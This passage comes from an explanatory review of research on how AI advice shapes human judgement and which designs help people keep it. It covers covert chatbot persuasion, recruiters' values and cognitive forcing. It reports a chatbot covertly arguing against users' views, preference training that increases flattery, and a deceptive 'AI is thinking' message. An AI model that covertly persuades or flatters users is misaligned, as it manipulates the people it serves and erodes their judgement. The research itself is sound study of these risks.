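Velez and colleagues tested this over eight weeks with 3,160 American voters who had already used the researchers' chatbot for a month. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

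Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

The effect was small partly because people rarely encountered the arguments. The subject never came up for 40% of the group, even though the researchers tried to encourage it by adding economic news and suggested topics for the last three weeks. Mentions were also brief, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. But low exposure does not fully explain the small effect, because people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their opinions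 moved no further.

The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a conversation suited to the topic within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one within a week. Velez and colleagues caution that these groups were not random, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

Fading limits how far small influences can add up. Suppose each exposure changes a person's judgement by *e*, and a share *r* of the accumulated change survives until the next exposure. After many exposures, the total change approaches

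*e* ÷ (1 − *r*).

In the social media test, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. If effects always faded at that rate, exposure every three weeks would eventually produce 2.5 times the effect of a single exposure, weekly exposure about 6 times, and daily exposure about 42 times. These figures are only illustrative, because the 60% is imprecise and repeated arguments probably lose force. But they show why a tool used daily could have a much larger long-term effect than an occasional political argument.

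The experiment is good evidence that a company could not greatly change opinions within two months by secretly telling a chatbot to promote one policy. Users also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a more forceful attempt might drive them away.

The chatbot experiment is much weaker evidence about professional judgement. A recruiter who uses a shortlisting program encounters its preferences in every shortlist, and she may have no firm view on how much a career gap should count. The program could also strengthen a view she already holds, whereas the chatbot argued against people's views. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves in several kinds of task. None of these studies followed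 professionals' values for years, so it is unknown whether such changes keep growing.

### What is wrong with an influence that people do not notice?

People absorb many values from parents and colleagues without noticing. Someone who learned to value honesty from her grandmother is no less autonomous for having forgotten where she learned it. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference disempowering in itself, and they regard children's deference to their parents as appropriate.

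The premise that people can neither endorse nor reject a change they cannot notice is close to true by definition, but the experiments show only that people often do not notice a change, which leaves open whether they could. Buijsman and colleagues require only that a person could in principle become aware of the change, and a recruiter might notice it if she saw a record of her past decisions. People can also endorse a value without knowing that it is new or where it came from.

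The philosopher John Christman's historical account of autonomy explains why the grandmother's influence is harmless. On his account, a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it, meaning she would not want to disown it, after reflecting without distortion on how she came to hold it. She doesn't need to have actually reflected on it. The woman who values honesty would probably be happy to learn where she got it, but a recruiter might be appalled to learn that her suspicion of career gaps came from a program that had learned it from decades of discriminatory hiring.

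On this account, a value can be authentic even if a person acquired it without noticing. Noticing still matters in practice, because the recruiter cannot disown the program's influence until she knows about it.

It is difficult to check whether anything distorts her reflection, since the program may also have changed the standards she reflects with. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who write with an AI assistant start to evaluate its suggestions instead of composing their own text. These writers felt in full control and did not notice the assistant's influence. A writer could sincerely approve every sentence she accepts and still end up with an essay she would not have written on her own, because the assistant determined which ideas she considered.

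A defender of the argument could reply that AI systems differ from parents in their scale, their uniformity and their suppliers' interests. Scale matters mainly because of its effects on society. Mor Naaman, who worked on the newer writing experiments, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. But a recruiter's view is no less her own if 100,000 other recruiters got it from the same program.

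Uniformity can also affect the individual. Suppose a trainee learns from ten supervisors whose biases are independent and typically 5 points in size. If she averages their views, her own bias will typically be about 1.6 points (5 ÷ √10), whereas a single system with a 5-point bias could pass on all of it. Supervisors who disagree also give her a reason to reflect. However, members of a profession often share a prejudice, and a system without that prejudice could be the first to show her an alternative.

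The best reason to treat a system differently from a parent is its supplier's interests. If a company profits from a change in someone's values, that person has a good reason to disown the change when they find out. The company need not have intended the change, since some philosophers think that carelessness about influencing people can also count as manipulation. But this reason does not apply to all AI advice, because some suppliers gain nothing from changing their users' values. It also applies to some employers and parents, who do gain from changing the values of their employees and children.

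### How could a study detect a change that people would reject?

Christman's account suggests an experiment in which researchers tell people how their judgement changed and see whether they keep the change. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar experiment on shopping, in which participants chose between keeping a book they had selected and taking a cash bonus, and could reconsider after a debriefing. The share who kept the book fell by 1 to 5 percentage points after the debriefing, depending on the version of the experiment. This understates the share of persuaded participants who changed their minds, because the figure also counts people who would have wanted the book anyway.

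General warnings about AI are a poor substitute for showing writers what it changed in their text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment with 669 writers, some of whom were warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. The writers may not have minded the distortion, or may not have noticed it in their own paragraphs.

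A study of professional values could use fictional job applicants. Researchers would first record how often recruiters reject applicants who have a career gap but are otherwise as good as the rest. They would then randomly assign each recruiter either a program that penalises gaps or a neutral one. Six months later, the recruiters would judge new applicants without the program. Finally, the researchers would show each recruiter how her decisions had changed and what her program had favoured, then ask her to judge another set of applicants. The results might look like these invented figures.

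| Program | Applicants with a gap rejected at the start | After six months | After seeing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises career gaps | 30% | 40% | 34% |
| Neutral | 30% | 32% | 31% |

After six months, the rejection rate is 40% with the biased program and 32% with the neutral one, a difference of 8 percentage points. After the recruiters see their records, the rates are 34% and 31%, a difference of 3 points, so the recruiters have reversed 5 of the 8 points that the biased program added. The neutral group is needed because some recruiters might return to their earlier decisions just to appear consistent.

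The remaining 3 points are harder to interpret. The recruiters may have decided that gaps should count for more, or the program may have changed the standards by which they judged their own records. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking recruiters at the start which reasons would justify counting a gap against someone, then comparing those answers with the reasons they later give for keeping the change. They could also ask recruiters to estimate their original rejection rate before showing it to them. A recruiter who remembers rejecting 40% when she had rejected 30% has probably not noticed that her judgement changed.

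## Which designs help users keep their own judgement?

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no explicit effect. Most of the negative influences the review lists are conditions such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the system, rather than designs that backfired. Among the designs meant to help, making people think before they accept advice and offering them a second opinion had positive effects, while common kinds of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty did not. These counts weight small and large studies equally, and they do not show how much a design burdened its users or whether its benefit lasted.

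### Thinking before accepting advice

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Decision support can do something similar through cognitive forcing, which withholds advice or asks the user to do something first, so that she thinks about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. One asked people to decide before they saw the advice, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request.

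The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
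| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Judging from the table, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an ordinary explanation and 67% with forcing. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, it would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

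Deciding first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants adopted the AI's answer in 82% of disagreements when they were least confident in their own answer, and in 36% when they were most confident. Higher confidence was still linked to less switching after the analysis accounted for who was right, so a person who is confidently wrong may gain little from good advice.

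Later tests of forced reflection had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three designs meant to force reflection did not reduce that bias.

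What the software asks people to think about may affect how well they keep their own judgement. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. Yet people thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful.

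*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that systems that use cognitive forcing still explain only the answer they recommend. It proposes software that helps people test their own hypotheses instead. A doctor who suspects either pneumonia or heart failure could ask to see the evidence for and against each. She would have no recommendation to copy, although a poor selection of evidence could still mislead her.

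### Uncertainty, warnings and withheld advice

A confidence score is the simplest way to tell users when to doubt an answer, but it does not stop over-reliance by itself. The assistant in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments showed one with every answer, and doctors with high trust still accepted about a quarter of its wrong diagnoses. Chatbots may help by expressing uncertainty in words. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" reduced over-reliance when people looked up information.

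Warnings about unusual inputs, which Buijsman and colleagues recommend, are better supported by reasoning than by evidence. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a detector flags 30 of those 50 and 48 of the 950 correct answers. About 38% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with about 2% of the others, so a doctor knows which answers most need checking. However, the detector misses 20 errors, and she may check those cases less carefully because she expects a warning if something is wrong. A test of the detector should therefore measure how many unflagged errors people accept, as well as how they respond to the flags.

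A system can also withhold advice on some decisions. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised them or told them it advised selectively, and then sometimes gave no advice. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received when the AI was selective, while others tended to accept less. When the AI always gave advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable also accepted less of it as the session went on, which the researchers attribute to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view.

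The AI withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was always sound. This isolated people's reaction to a selective adviser, but meant the experiment could detect only a change in under-reliance. Knowledgeable users might also accept more wrong advice from a system described as giving advice only when it is useful.

### Support that adapts to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested help that appears only when a person's trust is very low or very high. The next piece of advice came with reasons to believe it if the participant's latest trust rating was below 5 out of 10, and with reasons why it might be wrong if the rating was above 8. In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1, a small language model. The table covers cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed.

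| | Same advice for everyone | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Experiments with a simulated assistant, including some with doctors, had similar results. Explanations generally helped less when people saw them every time, and supporting explanations shown every time made doctors less accurate. Making people wait ten seconds before responding to the advice also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that "the AI is thinking" did not make distrustful people use good advice more. The message was also untrue, so using it in a product would deceive users.

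The benefit may be smaller than it appears in the table. The explanations could change who reports low or high trust later in the session, so the two columns may describe different mixes of people. The improvements were generally smaller when the researchers included disagreements at every level of trust.

High trust can also be justified. A doctor who rates her trust in a system at 9 out of 10 may be right if it seldom errs, and repeatedly giving her reasons to doubt it could lead her to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the system's reliability instead. That would be difficult in most workplaces, because their method relied on frequent trust ratings and immediate feedback on every answer. Each participant worked through only 30 problems, so the experiments cannot show whether people would keep reading the explanations after months of use.

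### Hints and feedback instead of answers

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes that favour guiding questions over finished answers. In the school experiment described earlier, a tutor of this kind avoided most of the estimated loss in exam scores but did not produce a gain. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues note in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. Users can also get the full answer from another chatbot.

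Maier and colleagues kept full answers available and tried to change how people used them. In their experiment, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. After each practice problem, some people read a short note on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had not asked for the full answer, and 1 point if they had.

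| Group | Problems on which people requested the full answer | Right answers in the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Among people who practised with AI, those who received feedback requested fewer full answers and scored about 5 percentage points higher in the test than those who did not. The evidence is borderline, because both results were significant in a one-sided analysis, which checks only for the predicted improvement, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided one. People who received feedback also scored only about as well as those who had practised without AI, and feedback did not clearly improve their ability to judge their own performance.

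The points made people use the assistant less but didn't improve their test scores. Simply discouraging AI use might therefore protect employees' skills less than an employer expects, because people would also ask for fewer useful hints.

The assistant gave full answers only on request, and this default may have mattered more than either addition. Fewer than 40% of people in Maier and colleagues' AI-only group ever requested a full answer, whereas 61% of those with AI in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment said they had used it mainly for answers. Having to ask may have been enough to make people try the problem first. Maier and colleagues did not test this, since they had no group whose assistant gave full answers by default.

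### Regular practice without the system

Unaided practice is the most direct way to protect a skill, but Buijsman and colleagues argue for it by analogy and do not test it. How often people would need to practise is unknown.

The Polish colonoscopy study is a reason to doubt that occasional unaided work is enough to preserve skill. If AI caused the fall in the doctors' detection rate, their regular days without the tool did not prevent it. Ordinary work may be poor practice because a doctor who misses a growth seldom finds out.

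Practice on archived cases with known diagnoses would give doctors that feedback. A radiologist who read 20 archived scans a month, at three minutes each, would spend 12 hours a year on it. The hospital would also get a regular measure of her unaided performance. To find out whether the practice worked, the hospital could assign the sessions to a random half of its radiologists and test everyone a year later.

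### Separate readings in breast screening

In the designs so far, the user has to assess the system's advice. The alternative is to give the person and the system separate work. In Buijsman and colleagues' screening example, taken from a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), a radiologist and an AI read each mammogram independently, and either can refer the woman for further tests. According to Buijsman and colleagues, this saved a lot of work and improved detection compared with the usual two radiologists.

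Independent reading helps because the radiologist searches the whole image without knowing what the AI found. In the small British eye-tracking study described earlier, readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they saw its marks. Suppose an AI finds 80 of 100 cancers. At those rates, a radiologist working separately would find about 14 of the other 20, for a total of 94, while one who saw the AI's marks would find about 8, for a total of 88 even if she accepted every correct mark.

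The drawback is more false alarms. If the radiologist and the AI each wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and their mistakes are independent, almost 10% of healthy women will be flagged by at least one of them. A clinic could have a second radiologist review the flagged images before calling women back, but that would use up some of the time saved.

AI-supported reading can also improve screening. In the large Swedish trial that Sánchez reports, it found more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists, with no more false alarms. Neither Swedish study compares separate reading with AI-supported reading, so they do not show which is better. Their detection rates also do not show how well the radiologists would read alone after years of either arrangement.

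Buijsman and colleagues think people are poor at checking a system. They cite research in which drivers who trusted a self-driving system more took longer to react. This slowing did not occur when drivers did the steering themselves, with nudges from the system. In another study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. These comparisons come from very different tasks, and the model's mistakes may partly explain the consultants' result.

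### Training chatbots against over-reliance

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that language models express uncertainty more accurately and sound less like people. They also propose that the software around a model display its limits at the start or require an extra click before an important step. Users could learn where models tend to fail, though the trained physicians in Pakistan show that a course alone may not be enough.

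Developers can test such measures by planting errors in a chatbot's answers and checking whether people reject more of the wrong answers without also rejecting more of the right ones.

Training creates a further problem, because developers often use people's preferences to decide which replies a model should give. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour. For two possible replies, the ideal result of this training is

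new odds of the first reply = old odds × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*),

where *p* is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the first reply, and a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour.

Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her partner. One reply tells her to leave, and the other asks what she wants from the relationship. Before training, the model is equally likely to give either reply, and people prefer the first in 70% of comparisons. With *β* = 1, training makes the model tell her to leave 70% of the time. With *β* = 0.25, it does so 97% of the time. A moderate preference among users can therefore lead the model to give the same reply almost every time. The formula doesn't account for whether the woman later thinks the decision was right for her.

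There is only indirect evidence that training chatbots on user approval leads them to give replies that weaken users' judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback increased flattery and raters often preferred confident answers whether or not they were correct. Claude conversations that researchers flagged for disempowerment potential also received a higher share of thumbs up than average. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But Sharma and colleagues found that choosing the replies a preference model scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering. Training on approval creates an incentive to produce such replies wherever users prefer them, but its effect on current chatbots is unclear.

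Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewards that penalise unwarranted certainty. For personal decisions, developers could also give weight to ratings that users make weeks later, when they know more about the consequences. These ratings would still miss harm that users do not notice.

### What friction costs

People may dislike friction less than designers fear. Participants in the 2021 experiment rated cognitive forcing as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they were about as willing to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78, a difference that could be chance). Ghosh and colleagues summarise the experiment more negatively, as showing that users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

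The time that pauses add is easier to predict. A ten-second pause in each of 200 cases adds about 33 minutes to a working day. Limiting pauses to cases with a warning sign would reduce this time, but only if the signs are reliable.

Friction may also help some people more than others. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that cognitive forcing was most useful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The 2021 data support this only in part. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient, rising from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively.

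Adapting prompts to each user could spare experts unnecessary interruptions, but de Jong points out that the system would then have to assess the user's competence, and someone would have to decide who needs help to think. A senior doctor could reasonably see having to justify every decision to a program as a loss of autonomy.

Almost all of these designs have been tested only in single sessions. With daily use, people may learn to click through a prompt without thinking, as they do with computer security warnings. De Jong also raises the possibility that people come to depend on the prompts. For example, a doctor who questions a diagnosis only when the software prompts her may stop doing so when the hospital changes software. The longer studies he cites mostly track trust and reliance. One exception followed chess players who used AI feedback, and whether they improved or stagnated depended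 on how they chose to use it.

Even a design that protects skills for years may be hard to sell. If two products give equally good advice and one adds ten seconds to every case, a hospital under pressure to treat more patients has a reason to buy the faster one.
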